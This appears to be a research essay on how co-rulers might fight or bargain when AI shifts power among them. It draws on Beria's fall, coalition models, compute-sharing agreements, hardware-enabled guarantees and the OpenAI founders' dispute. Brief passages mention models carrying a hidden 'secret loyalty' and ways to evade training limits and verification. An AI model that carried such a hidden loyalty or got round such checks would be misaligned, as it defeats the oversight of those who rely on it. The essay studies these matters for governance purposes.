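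Beria's colleagues could see part of his build-up. Semukhina and Reynolds record in *Soviet Police Developments, 1953–1985* that the two security ministries merged under Beria ten days after Stalin's death, and that he then replaced key personnel to ensure loyalty. But he also promoted an amnesty for prisoners and gave up most of the ministry's economic functions. A colleague could have read these measures as a bid for popularity or as sincere reform, so the signal was noisy in the way Svolik's model assumes.

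On 26 June a group of generals arrested Beria at a meeting of the Presidium, the party's top body. According to the news site Babel, Beria was so sure he was invulnerable that he didn't take Malenkov and Khrushchev seriously as rivals. They had recruited Marshal Georgy Zhukov, and with him part of the army. According to notes to a telegram from the British Commonwealth Relations Office (1953), the new leaders arrested two of Beria's associates, Dekanozov and Meshik, on 30 June and had them shot on 23 December, the day Beria himself was executed.

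The documents from those weeks provide limited evidence about motives. The Central Committee met in early July to condemn Beria, and the minutes in the Central Committee CPSU's *Beria is Condemned* (1953) list Avraamy Zaveniagin, a senior manager of the nuclear project, among the seven main speakers at one evening session. Malenkov accused the committee that Beria headed of deciding to test a hydrogen bomb without informing the party leadership or the government. If that was true, it was a serious breach of shared rule. But Malenkov was justifying an arrest already made, and speakers at the meeting also made wild charges, including that Beria had served foreign powers.

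Beria's own words are no more reliable, because he was a prisoner writing to Malenkov, who could spare him. In the *Letter from Beria to Malenkov, 1 July 1953*, written five days after his arrest, he called his behaviour towards Malenkov inexcusable and insisted that he had worked to maintain the new leadership.

Khrushchev later said that Beria had planned to remove his colleagues, but he had every reason to say so, and no reliable document shows such a plan. Historians also disagree about whether the colleagues acted mainly out of fear or because they opposed Beria's policies, for instance on East Germany. Shih (2023), reviewing a book by the political scientist Joseph Torigian, reports that Torigian gives policy a small role and holds that personal prestige and the ability to mobilise the army and police decided the struggles after Stalin and Mao. A 1953 British intelligence appraisal,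 summarised in Time's *RUSSIA*, likewise described a fight between individual bosses.

Fear seems a plausible motive. Beria's colleagues had watched Stalin kill former colleagues with the help of the secret police, which Beria now commanded, so they could think waiting was dangerous even without proof of a plot. Their move against him fits a preventive strike on incomplete evidence, but it also fits ambition, since both Malenkov and Khrushchev stood to gain from his removal.

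The case fits less well with the claim that the threat of a strike deters build-ups that others can see. Beria merged the ministries openly and apparently didn't expect an attack. A threat can deter only someone who knows about it, and plotters who need surprise can't reveal theirs. Beria's colleagues had to hide their intentions because he could have arrested them first.

Control of the nuclear project didn't protect Beria either. He couldn't use a bomb against colleagues in the same room, and the scientists kept working under new leadership, testing the hydrogen bomb in August. Zhukov's officers could arrest him because they did not answer to him. By some participants' accounts, they entered the Kremlin in another minister's car to get past guards who did answer to him. If Beria had controlled an AI that ran both the army and the Kremlin gates, Malenkov and Khrushchev would have had no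 comparable force to call on.

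## Three or more rulers and alliances against the one pulling ahead

The bargaining examples so far involved only A and B. If a third ruler, C, is pulling ahead, A and B can combine, and together they may be strong enough to stop C. Whether they join forces depends largely on what each expects the other to do once C is gone.

### Why three unequal rulers can hold together

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, a 2008 paper by the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, models this problem. Each member of a ruling group has a fixed amount of power, like a number of battalions. The side with more power always wins, rather than just being more likely to win. Members who together hold more power than the rest can therefore expel them, and those who remain at the end divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise not to expel an ally later.

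*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) explains that a group of two almost never lasts under these rules, because the stronger member expels the weaker one unless they are exactly equal.

Now suppose A has a power of 3, B has 4 and C has 5. Any two of them could expel the third, but one of the two would regret it.

| Pair | Their power against the third ruler's | What would happen next |
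|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 against 5 | B expels A |
| A and C | 8 against 4 | C expels A |
| B and C | 9 against 3 | C expels B |

A refuses to join either of the others, and B refuses to join C. No pair forms, so the three stay together and receive 25%, 33% and 42% of the spoils. Fear of being alone with a stronger ruler keeps them together without a court or any trust in one another.

### C rises from 5 to 8

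Suppose better AI raises C's power to 8 while A and B stay at 3 and 4. C then outweighs A and B combined, 8 to 7, and can expel both. They would lose even if they trusted each other completely and allied against C.

The trio collapses if C outweighs A and B combined. This would happen if C passed 7, or if C stayed at 5 and A fell below 1. C could push A below 1 by locking A out of the AI systems that A's ministries run on. B therefore has a reason to protect A's access, even if B cares nothing for A.

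How big a lead C needs depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose that power is proportional to AI capability and that A and B are equally capable, both three months behind C. C is more powerful than A and B combined if capability doubles in less than three months. In the earlier example based on METR's estimate, capability doubled every three months, so C would only equal them. A larger group is harder to overpower if its members act together. Against four such followers, C would need capability to double in less than six weeks, and against eight, in less than a month.

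Adding up the followers' power may also overstate their combined strength. If C's advantage is a better model rather than more chips, A and B may gain little by pooling their chips.

### Would A and B strike while C is still at 5?

A and B can foresee the shift in power and together still have 7 against C's 5, so they would win if they attacked now. The 2008 model doesn't cover this situation, because power in it stays fixed, but its rules can be extended to a group whose members expect a shift.

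B wants to strike because C will expel B next year if B waits, whereas after a successful strike B can expel A and rule alone. A is expelled either way. If A waits, A receives 25% of this year's spoils before C expels A. If A joins the strike, B expels A sooner. A therefore does slightly better by waiting, and B can't win without A. On these assumptions, the two most threatened rulers let C rise, although together they could have stopped C.

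B would naturally promise to spare A, but laboratory experiments suggest that A should be sceptical. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) had participants fight a common enemy in alliances that could break up after victory. Former allies then fought each other harder than strangers did. The participants anticipated this and put less effort into the joint fight than they did when victory led to an equal, peaceful split. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over*, the allies together put in half as much effort as their enemy.

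In a later experiment, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that allies were more likely to fight each other when peaceful sharing would have given them unequal amounts. Allowing non-binding promises not to attack each other didn't make peace more likely. The participants played for modest stakes and could leave afterwards, so the results are weak evidence of how often real rulers would betray each other. But they do count against the idea that fighting side by side creates enough loyalty to replace a guarantee.

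### What could bring A into the alliance

A's refusal depends heavily on the rule that the stronger side always wins. Suppose instead that each side's chance of winning is its share of the power in the fight. If A and B attack now, they beat C with probability 7/12, and A then beats B with probability 3/7, so A has a 25% chance of sole control. If they wait until C has 8, their chance of beating C falls to 7/15 and A's chance of sole control falls to 20%. Under this rule, A has a good reason to strike early, even though it expects to fight B afterwards.

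A and B could also divide C's power. In the 2008 model, C's power disappears when C does, but data centres would remain for others to take. If A took 3 of C's 5 units and B took 2, both would have 6 and neither could expel the other. B should accept this, since having half of the total is better than losing everything when C reaches 8.

But this solution makes the original trio less safe. If any two rulers could make themselves exactly equal by dividing the third one's chips, they could gain by expelling that ruler even when nobody was pulling ahead. A balance of 6 to 6 is also fragile, because the next good training run could make it 7 to 6, which in a group of two is enough for one ruler to expel the other.

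A might be safest joining B to weaken C without removing C. If A's power is 3 and B's is 4, the three can keep ruling together as long as C's power is between 1 and 7. Above 7, C can expel the other two, and below 1, B outweighs A and C combined. A and B could therefore agree to sabotage C's new data centre, but A would want to stop well before C was powerless, while B might want to continue.

A fourth ruler can change the result. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a group with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest member, D, outweighs any two of the others but not all three, who have 12 between them. Expelling D would put the three back in the stable 3-4-5 arrangement, where none of them has to fear being expelled next, so they do it at once. If AI had first raised D's power above 12, the three could not have expelled D.

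Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin suggest that this example fits the fall of Beria, with Beria as the member whose power is 10. Adding Stalin as a fifth member with a power of 20 makes the whole group stable. The other four have a combined power of 22 and could expel Stalin, but Beria would refuse to join them because he would be expelled next. The numbers illustrate a story that was already known, and nobody has measured Beria's power. Later events fit the example less well. Within about four years of Beria's arrest, Khrushchev had driven Malenkov out of the leadership, so the balance among the survivors either shifted or was never as stable as the example's 3, 4 and 5.

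The outcome the rulers can expect from an alliance therefore depends on who would be left after it succeeded. A and B hesitate because only the two of them would be left, whereas the three who faced D could rely on the third to restrain the stronger of any two.

### Alliances between countries

There is some historical evidence that weaker powers do combine. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) examined three periods when three great powers dominated a region: the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, and China in the third and sixth centuries AD. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest.

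Motin explains this with an example in which the winners absorb the loser's power. Three countries have 9, 6 and 3 points of power. If the weakest helps the strongest to defeat the middle one, the two winners end up with 13 and 5. If it helps the middle one to defeat the strongest, they end up with 12 and 6. The weakest country is better off in the second case, although its former ally is now twice as strong as it is.

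A country can survive beside a neighbour with twice its power because conquest is difficult and borders can be defended, but a co-ruler has much less protection from a colleague in the same building with twice their power. The historical pattern therefore probably makes alliances against a rising co-ruler look easier than they would be. The pattern also rests on three systems from the distant past, which Motin argues were especially prone to major wars.

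Motin adds that when one of three powers suddenly declines, the other two race to seize what it has left. Something similar could happen if AI replaced the soldiers A's position depended on. B would have to take over A's remaining assets quickly, or C might use them to become stronger than B.

Forming an alliance also takes time, during which C can act. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, point out that an alliance is itself a power shift, so its target may attack before it takes effect. In their model, two states may need several attempts to put an alliance into force, and they can sometimes prevent an attack by making concessions to the target or by limiting the alliance's strength or speed. They cite the 1990 talks that brought a united Germany into NATO. Large loans to the Soviet Union, limits on NATO troops and a timetable for Soviet withdrawal helped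 win Soviet consent.

Such attacks seem to be uncommon. Benson and Smith examined the wars of 1817 to 2007 and found little evidence that a coming alliance had provoked any of them. Their explanation is that the alliances most worth attacking are often complete before an attack could stop them. In a summary of the published version, however, Benson and Smith (2022) stress that an expected alliance can be provocative, and give the Taiwan Straits crisis of 1954 as an example.

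A and B could agree on a plan in one private conversation, leaving C very little time to react. If they also had to connect their data centres or put their robots under a joint command, that could take weeks, and C might notice. An alliance that only has to arrest C is therefore less likely to provoke C than one that has to keep C in check for years.

The timing of power shifts may matter as much as the current balance of power. *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that adds a third actor to the standard bargaining model of war, finds that changes that cause alliances to shift may lead to war, and that the alliances that form over time may differ from those one would predict from the balance of power at a single moment.

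### When each member waits for another

In the 3-4-5 group, a move against C needs both A and B, so neither can leave the work to the other. In a larger group, some members aren't needed for such a move. Everyone but the leader benefits if somebody restrains the leader, but anyone who tries and fails may go to prison or die. Each is therefore tempted to wait for someone else to act, which economists call free riding.

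A standard piece of game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, shows how this grows with numbers. Suppose that one person's resistance is enough to restrain the leader, and that resisting costs half as much as each member gains from the leader's restraint. Let q be the probability that any one of the n members stays silent. Members are undecided between acting and waiting when:

q^(n−1) = cost ÷ benefit = 0.5

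With two members, each resists half of the time, and there is a 25% chance that nobody does. A group of ten has more people who could resist, but each does so only about 7% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 46%.

A 2026 statistical analysis of autocracies since 1946, covering 2,515 country-years, found a pattern consistent with free riding. It measured resistance by counting attempts by insiders to replace the leader while keeping the regime. The military attempted fewer of these coups when the ruling party's elite was stronger, and party officials attempted fewer when the military was stronger. The estimated probability of at least one military attempt was above one half in a country with a weak party, but fell almost to zero if the same country developed a strong party elite.

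The analysis also covered armies that rely more on armoured vehicles than on soldiers, because such armies find coups harder to carry out. If party officials normally leave resistance to the generals, they should act more often themselves when the generals are less able to. Party-led attempts were indeed 12% more likely for each standard-deviation increase in mechanisation. By the same logic, civilian co-rulers might become more willing to act if robots replaced the army's officers, because nobody else could resist on their behalf. But the data cover armies whose vehicles had human crews, and robots that obeyed C could make civilian resistance hopeless too.

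The absence of a coup may mean that members are content with the leader, a possibility the analysis tried to separate out statistically, or that they are divided. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that a lack of cohesion can deprive members of influence over a dictator even where power is widely shared. Members who distrust one another may stay quiet because they fear that a rival will side with the leader, rather than because they hope to free ride on a rival who acts first. Distrust and free riding both predict fewer coups when there are more strong elites, and the mechanisation result only partly favours free riding.

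The two problems call for different numbers of co-rulers. A larger group makes it harder for C to outweigh everyone else and reassures A that someone will be left to restrain B. It also gives each member more people to wait for. A rule naming in advance who must act, and on what evidence, might reduce the waiting, but C would then know whom to arrest first.

### New allies for the leader

C could try to split the others by offering A a generous share in return for help against B. A has reason to refuse, because C could reopen the deal once B was gone. *Too Big to Prevail* (2021) tested this in an experiment with one strong player and three weak ones, who had to form a coalition to win a prize. When the players settled the split only after the coalition had formed, the strong player's extra power could become a disadvantage, because joining the strong player offered a better chance of winning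 but a weaker position in the bargaining afterwards.

C may do better by recruiting allies from outside the ruling group. If C has a power of 5 and recruits someone with a power of 3, C's side has 8 and outweighs A and B, even if C's own AI doesn't improve. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suspects that AI could create such allies, since new sources of wealth let leaders bring in people who weaken the established elites. Kaire's main example is China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the new commission that oversees science and technology, and where the state promotes AI firms that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire adds that the extent of this effect is not yet known.

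Under the 2008 model's rules, a recruit with a power of 3 should refuse C's offer, just as A does, because C would no longer need the recruit after expelling A and B. C would therefore look for people who already depended on C for their wealth and position and would lose both if they refused.

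## Sharing control of the AI instead of its proceeds

In the earlier examples, B tried to buy off A with a larger share of the proceeds while keeping the AI lead that was about to leave A almost powerless. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why anyone would bargain like that. If the coming power shift prevents a deal, B can offer to shrink the shift by handing over chips, sharing models or slowing research. This is the most serious objection to the claim that fast shifts lead to conflict.

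### Bargaining over the lead itself

Chadefaux begins with a standard model in which two countries divide a territory in two successive rounds, and a large enough power shift between the rounds makes war unavoidable. Chadefaux then lets them divide military resources as well as territory, with each side's share in the first round determining its chance of winning a war in the second. War then never occurs, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. The rising country's promise about the second round still can't be trusted on its own, but handing over resources in the first round reduces what that country could win by fighting in the second, so it no longer gains by breaking the promise.

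B would have to give up only part of its lead. In the running example, A's power is 0.41 now and will be 0.11 in a year, and a fight would destroy a tenth of the spoils. By the earlier test, an acceptable division exists if A's power next year is at least 0.26. B could achieve this by slowing its research so that capability doubles every two months instead of every month. B could also keep its current pace but give A each new model within about six weeks, instead of leaving A three months behind. Either way, B could still get as much as 12.6 of the 20 units of spoils, compared with 10.6 from fighting. If B will set the terms of every later division, A needs more protection, so its power has to stay above 0.37 and the models have to arrive within about three weeks.

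States have made bargains of this kind. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States was building one that would soon overtake it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France, Germany and their partners put coal and steel under a joint High Authority. France and Germany would have needed both materials for a war. The Authority could fine members but not physically stop them, though Chadefaux argues that its monitoring would still have given early warning of a build-up.

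These cases show that rivals do negotiate over the sources of their power. They are weaker evidence that the negotiations prevented wars, because Britain and the United States might never have fought, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty. Chadefaux suggests that the record understates how often such bargains work, since many states hold back without formal talks. That seems plausible but is hard to check.

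### Leads that are hard to give away

Some sources of power can't be transferred. B can't unlearn an algorithm, for example. Chadefaux replies that skill and knowledge mostly multiply the effect of material resources, so a country can offset them by giving up more of those resources. If B's algorithms got four times as much out of each chip as A's did, B could let A have four times as many chips. Extra chips wouldn't help A if only B's newest model could do a certain job at all.

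A bargain can also fail because a resource comes in large units. Chadefaux's example is a country's first nuclear weapon, and model weights raise the same difficulty. The rising side may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure the other side and one so large that the rising side itself becomes vulnerable.

Data centres earn money as well as running the army, so B would also lose income by handing them over. Chadefaux shows that Fearon's finding that such bargains end peacefully depends on the two sides being equally patient. Suppose B is seriously ill and cares mostly about this year, while A expects to rule for decades. A demands many of the data centres now to be safe later, but B won't give up this year's income for a future B barely values. They may then fight even though they could have negotiated over the data centres.

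Other people can also make it harder for B to share control. Each chip that B gives to A weakens B against C. In a version of the model with three countries, a rising country may prefer fighting one neighbour to making concessions that would leave it weak against another, although this version leaves out alliances. Leaders also face opposition at home. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi. Many on the right and in the army regarded his signing of a further naval agreement as treason. B's generals might see giving away the country's best AI model the same way.

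The model also ends after two rounds, whereas an AI research feedback loop would continue. If B handed over half of its chips today and kept doing faster research, the two would need another bargain next year. Co-rulers would therefore need an arrangement that keeps working as the technology improves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists several ways states could stop AI from upsetting the balance of power between them. Co-rulers could adapt four of these: caps on compute, shared models, a joint project and a mutual veto.

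### Equal shares of compute

If A, B and C each held a third of the chips, none of them could pull ahead by running more AI workers or more experiments. They would have to agree on which chips to count, count them, and make sure nobody was renting more elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement with a compute threshold must specify which types of chip need tracking. Its own analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards.

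B could still gain an edge by finding better algorithms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers used less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide to develop about half of the innovations in two well-known models. Nobody can reliably find every cluster that small. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a ruler trying to advance the frontier would eventually need enough chips to attract attention.

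A fairly small edge could cause conflict. Suppose A and B start with equal power, and that power is proportional to what each gets out of its chips. If A expects B to get 1.8 times as much as A from each chip a year from now, A expects its share of power to fall from 0.5 to about 0.36. If a fight would destroy a tenth of the spoils, no division of them would then prevent it. Algorithms have recently improved threefold a year, so a factor of 1.8 corresponds to a lead of just over six months.

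The rulers could therefore agree to share research results as well as chips. Scher catalogues 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing banned AI research, and several of them could also reveal research that B was hiding from A. These include rewards for whistleblowers, AI systems that review code, and resident auditors like the inspectors the US government has stationed at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. If AI did most of the research, A could monitor B's AI researchers more intrusively than would be acceptable with people. But B could easily copy those researchers and hide the copies.

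A cap on what models can do also becomes harder to sustain if the number of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI. As compute grows during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, so the other has less time to respond. In one numerical example, cooperation is sustainable only until month 18.9. Co-rulers who chose such a cap would have to freeze the number of chips too, or keep improving their inspections.

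### The same models for everyone

Under a second arrangement, B could keep building the best models but would have to give A and C access to each one as soon as it was ready. The capability ratio would then depend only on how many chips each ruler had and how well they used them. A would need to know that B had no better model in reserve, that A's copy was the same as B's, and that B couldn't switch A's copy off.

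*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests a partial solution in which the developer releases an encrypted model that runs only on particular protected chips belonging to the recipient. The recipient could use the model privately and permanently but couldn't copy its weights, retrain it or remove its safeguards. This would protect A from being locked out and B from having the weights leaked. It wouldn't protect A from a secret loyalty, and might make one harder to find, because A could question the model but not examine its weights.

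B would still have each model first. If B's laboratory used a new model for research before declaring it ready, B could be working on its successor by the time A received it. An agreement would have to define "ready" by a date or a measurable stage of training, and A would need someone in the laboratory to check. Aarne and Petrie consider a stricter rule under which B's chips would not run a finished model until B had shared it. They think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model, and co-rulers have no such party.

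### One jointly run project

The three rulers could instead close their separate laboratories and put all frontier development into one project. No ruler would have a private lead as long as this was the only project. Each would have to verify that the others had no secret laboratory and that the project's staff weren't training the model to favour one ruler.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note the institute describes as work in progress, considers such a project among democratic countries. It argues that having several governments in control lowers the risk of autocracy, because if one becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. It also recommends fixing each member's voting weight in advance. If votes depended on population, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. For the same reason, co-rulers shouldn't tie votes to anything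 else AI can multiply, such as revenue or the number of robots a ruler commands.

Fixed votes would not make the three safe from one another. If two votes out of three were enough, B and C could legally cut A off from the only frontier AI in the country. If every decision needed all three, any one of them could bring the project to a halt. The director and the engineers who hold the keys could also become more powerful than the board, much as the invented company Apex came to dominate its council. And because everything would be in one place, a ruler whose guards seized the building would get all of it, whereas with three separate laboratories the other two rulers would still have something.

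### Training runs that need several signatures

Under the last arrangement, the rulers would keep their own data centres, but a large training run could start only after all three had approved it cryptographically. People usually compare this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie think such a veto would give a state that was falling behind the leverage to make the leading state slow down or share technology, though they don't expect states to use it regularly.

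The rulers would need to know that every large cluster was used within the rule and that each run matched the plan they had signed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several ways around limits on training. For instance, a developer can keep a run under the threshold and start from an existing powerful model, train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or use more compute when running the model. B could do any of these without asking for a signature.

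A veto also favours whoever is ahead when it takes effect. If B already had the best model, B could refuse every later request and keep the lead indefinitely, so A and C would want their models to catch up before the rule began. The rulers would also have to decide what happens when one of them doesn't answer a request. If a run may go ahead after two weeks of silence, B can get around A's veto by arresting A, but if it must wait for an answer, one ruler's death could stop all AI development in the country.

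### Guarantees built into the chips

All four arrangements rely on checks that one ruler could obstruct. Petrie and Aarne describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would build these checks into the AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could see all the data and instructions going in and out. The processor could sign statements such as "no model trained here used more than this much compute" without revealing anything else about the work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe its secret keys and could destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

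The rulers could use the processors only for verification, or also to enforce rules. If the processors enforced rules, they would not run forbidden computations. Changing the rules would require signatures from all or most of the rulers, so B couldn't abandon the agreement at will.

Aarne and Petrie nonetheless think that verification alone would probably be more stable between states. If one state stops complying, the others find out and can stop too. With enforced rules, one state might secretly learn how to defeat the mechanism while everyone else's chips stayed locked. It could also withhold its signature to prevent the others from lifting the restrictions. They make an exception for cases where breaking the rules for a few hours would be enough to gain a decisive advantage, but they don't consider that plausible at present. It is more plausible among co-rulers in one capital, where one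 could have another arrested within minutes. Co-rulers therefore have a stronger case for enforced rules than states do, but they would also have less time to recover if the rules failed to bind one of them.

A simple model by Aarne and Petrie suggests that an agreement between two states could last under fairly modest conditions. The conditions are that each side values winning the AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, that whoever breaks the agreement first has at most a 75% chance of winning, and that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping it. A little extra aversion to catastrophe is then enough to preserve the agreement. But a ruler who has half of the proceeds and cares only about that share would value winning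 at 2, which raises the value of breaking the agreement to 1.35. A struggle between co-rulers may also carry less risk of general catastrophe than a race between two great powers, which would make breaking the agreement even more attractive.

The mechanism has to be trustworthy, which is hard to ensure if one ruler's allies make the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that each side could supply its own guarantee processor, with the device locking if the two processors disagree. Inspectors could also test a random sample of devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised and inspectors tested one in every thousand of all devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device. If only one were compromised, the chance would fall to 0.1%, and one might be enough to extract a model's weights.

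The hardware for sharing control this way is not ready. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspections and coarse monitoring of electricity are deployable. Guarantee processors and tamper-resistant meters on chips still require research and have no working prototypes, and having several parties approve training runs is speculative. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect the first ones to compromise on security.

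*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would also remain in use for years with limited guarantees or none. If total compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, these chips would make up only about 9% of it two years after a complete switch to protected chips. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the old chips could by then do work that would have taken nine times as many at the time of the switch. That might be enough to reach a fixed level of dangerous capability in secret.

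Co-rulers have one advantage over states here, because they could start with much cruder methods. Three rulers with a handful of data centres could put three locks on each door and post guards from all three staffs inside. Aarne and Petrie say in a footnote that whoever controls the AI in a largely AI-based military will in effect control the country, so hardware guarantees could be valuable within a single state.

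### The recipient may use what it gets

In all these schemes, the ruler who is ahead gives something up. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, explains why a ruler might refuse to do that even if refusing provokes a revolt. Sharing power usually gives the other side soldiers, offices or territory, which it can use to demand more or to take over. A credible promise not to exploit this new strength could prevent a fight, but the recipient can't make one, so the ruler may prefer to fight now from a stronger position. Sharing control of the AI creates the same problem because A can't credibly promise not to use its new share against B.

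A 1979 peace agreement in Chad divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties. It also called for merging their armies, but before that happened the defence minister attacked the government with his own troops, and by 1982 he had won. Paine also reports that in Africa, members of ethnic groups with posts in the central government attempt coups, and succeed at them, more often than members of groups without posts. This is consistent with the argument, though rulers may also give posts to the groups that were already the most dangerous.

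The test from the running example can set limits on how much B can safely concede. A prefers to fight if its power will fall too far, and B prefers to fight if it concedes so much that its own power will fall too far. The table shows the range between these limits, starting from the present power of 0.41 for A and 0.59 for B.

| Share of the spoils a fight destroys | A's power next year if neither is to prefer fighting |
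|---|---|
| 2% | 0.36 to 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.26 to 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.12 to 0.69 |

So Chadefaux and Paine can both be right. A concession solves the problem if it leaves A's power within this range, but creates a new problem if it raises A's power above the range. The range is narrow when a takeover would destroy very little, which is also when A most needs protection.

This matters for a leader deciding whether to share weights or chips. Suppose B gives A the weights of its best model, and each leader's power then depends only on their share of the chips. If they have equal numbers of chips, A's power rises to 0.5 and B is safe enough. If A has three times as many, A's power rises to 0.75 and B would rather fight than share. B should check how the chips are distributed before releasing any weights, and might ask for some of A's chips in exchange. If B gives A chips instead, B can stop giving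 them as soon as A starts using them to prepare an attack. B could also offer protected access to the model, so that A can't retrain it or pass it on.

With a third ruler, a concession can be too small as well as too large. Suppose A has a power of 3, B has 4 and C has 8, and the stronger side always wins, as in the earlier model of coalitions. C could expel both of the others but wants to reassure them. If C transfers one unit to A, then A and B have 4 each and C has 7. A and B can now expel C together, and neither has to fear the other afterwards because they are equal. If C transfers two units to A, the three have 5, 4 and 6, and can keep ruling together for the same reason as the 3-4-5 group. Real rulers couldn't measure power this precisely, so C would have good reason to hesitate before giving up any.

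In one extension of Paine's model, the ruler sometimes gets a chance to break the deal, and giving the other side more power makes such chances rarer. Sharing power can then keep the peace, provided it helps the recipient defend its own position more than it helps it attack the ruler's. B could apply this by giving A things that are mainly useful for defence, such as an independent electricity supply, guards that run on A's own chips, or a veto over changes to the army's software. A copy of B's best hacking model would also make A safer, but B would have reason to fear that A would use it to attack.

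### The dispute among OpenAI's founders

OpenAI's founders have already argued over who should control a future AI. They started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and according to Michigan Public (2026), they were worried about any one person or for-profit company controlling AI. In early 2017 they concluded that they would need billions of dollars for compute. In July, according to emails published by OpenAI (2024), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever urged OpenAI to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. That summer the founders, including Elon Musk, agreed to create a for-profit company.

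They then disagreed about who would run it. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, full control and the post of chief executive. A message from Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, supports the claim about shares, describing Musk as fairly non-negotiable about holding 50 to 60 percent.

Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected in an email to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to the text reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much absolute control mattered to him. Although they objected to one person having final control of the technology, they offered in the same email to give up their own equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if that would keep Musk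 working with them.

Fear was not the only motive, since Musk and Sam Altman both wanted to be chief executive, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts. Altman eventually got the job. According to further notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which the company published to answer Musk's lawsuit, Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it before. In October 2017 he asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats and promise not to quit for some time. They never agreed, partly because Musk would have remained free to start a competitor. In November, Brockman wrote that their "great position of power" could disappear very quickly and that "we want him out". The founders considered removing Musk from the board but didn't. Musk resigned in February 2018 and started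 the rival company xAI in 2023.

Musk later sued, accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Brockman had admitted in a November 2017 journal entry that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit if they might become a for-profit company months later. The judge cited the entry in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The Miami Herald reports that Altman and Brockman testified at the trial about their concerns over Musk's all-or-nothing view of leadership.

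In May 2026, an advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), and Musk's lawyer announced an appeal. The questions before the court had included whether the founders' early communications created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman violated it (Fortune, 2026). The dismissal didn't settle either question because it rested on timing. The proceedings put the founders' private messages and testimony on record but didn't establish whose account of 2017 was right.

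The dispute is limited evidence about co-rulers because it is a single case, and much of the published record comes from OpenAI, which chose and annotated the documents to defend itself. It does show that people building AI worried about one partner's future control years before there was any AGI to control, and that Musk's assurances didn't settle their doubts. But the founders could go to court, and they could leave without danger. Musk kept his fortune when he left and built another AI company, whereas a co-ruler who left would leave the army and the data centres to the others.

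## Promises that could bind a ruler who has pulled ahead

If B refuses to slow its research or share its models, A's power will fall from 0.41 to 0.11 whatever else the rulers agree. B can then offer only a promise about the years after the shift. To keep A from striking now, the promise must guarantee A a minimum share of the later spoils, and something stronger than B's goodwill must hold B to it.

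### How large a share the promise must guarantee

Let x be A's share of this year's spoils and f the share A is certain to receive in every later year. In the bargaining model derived earlier, A does at least as well by accepting as by fighting now if:

f ≥ [a0 × (1 − c) − (1 − d) × x] ÷ d

In the running example (a0 = 0.41, c = 0.1 and d = 0.95), if B hands over all of this year's spoils (x = 1), f has to be at least the 34% found earlier. B would give A up to 44% today, because that leaves B as well off as fighting, but would leave A only 20% next year. The guarantee has to cover the difference.

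The share A needs depends on what A could win today, and A's future power, a1, doesn't appear in the formula. The share is therefore 34% whether A's power is about to fall to 0.2 or to zero. A steeper fall only gives B more reason to break the promise.

The next table shows how these limits depend on the damage a fight would do, if A gets all of this year's spoils.

| Share of the spoils a fight destroys | Smallest guaranteed share A accepts | Largest share B would guarantee today | Most B would leave A next year without a guarantee |
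|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37% | 39% | 13% |
| 10% | 34% | 44% | 20% |
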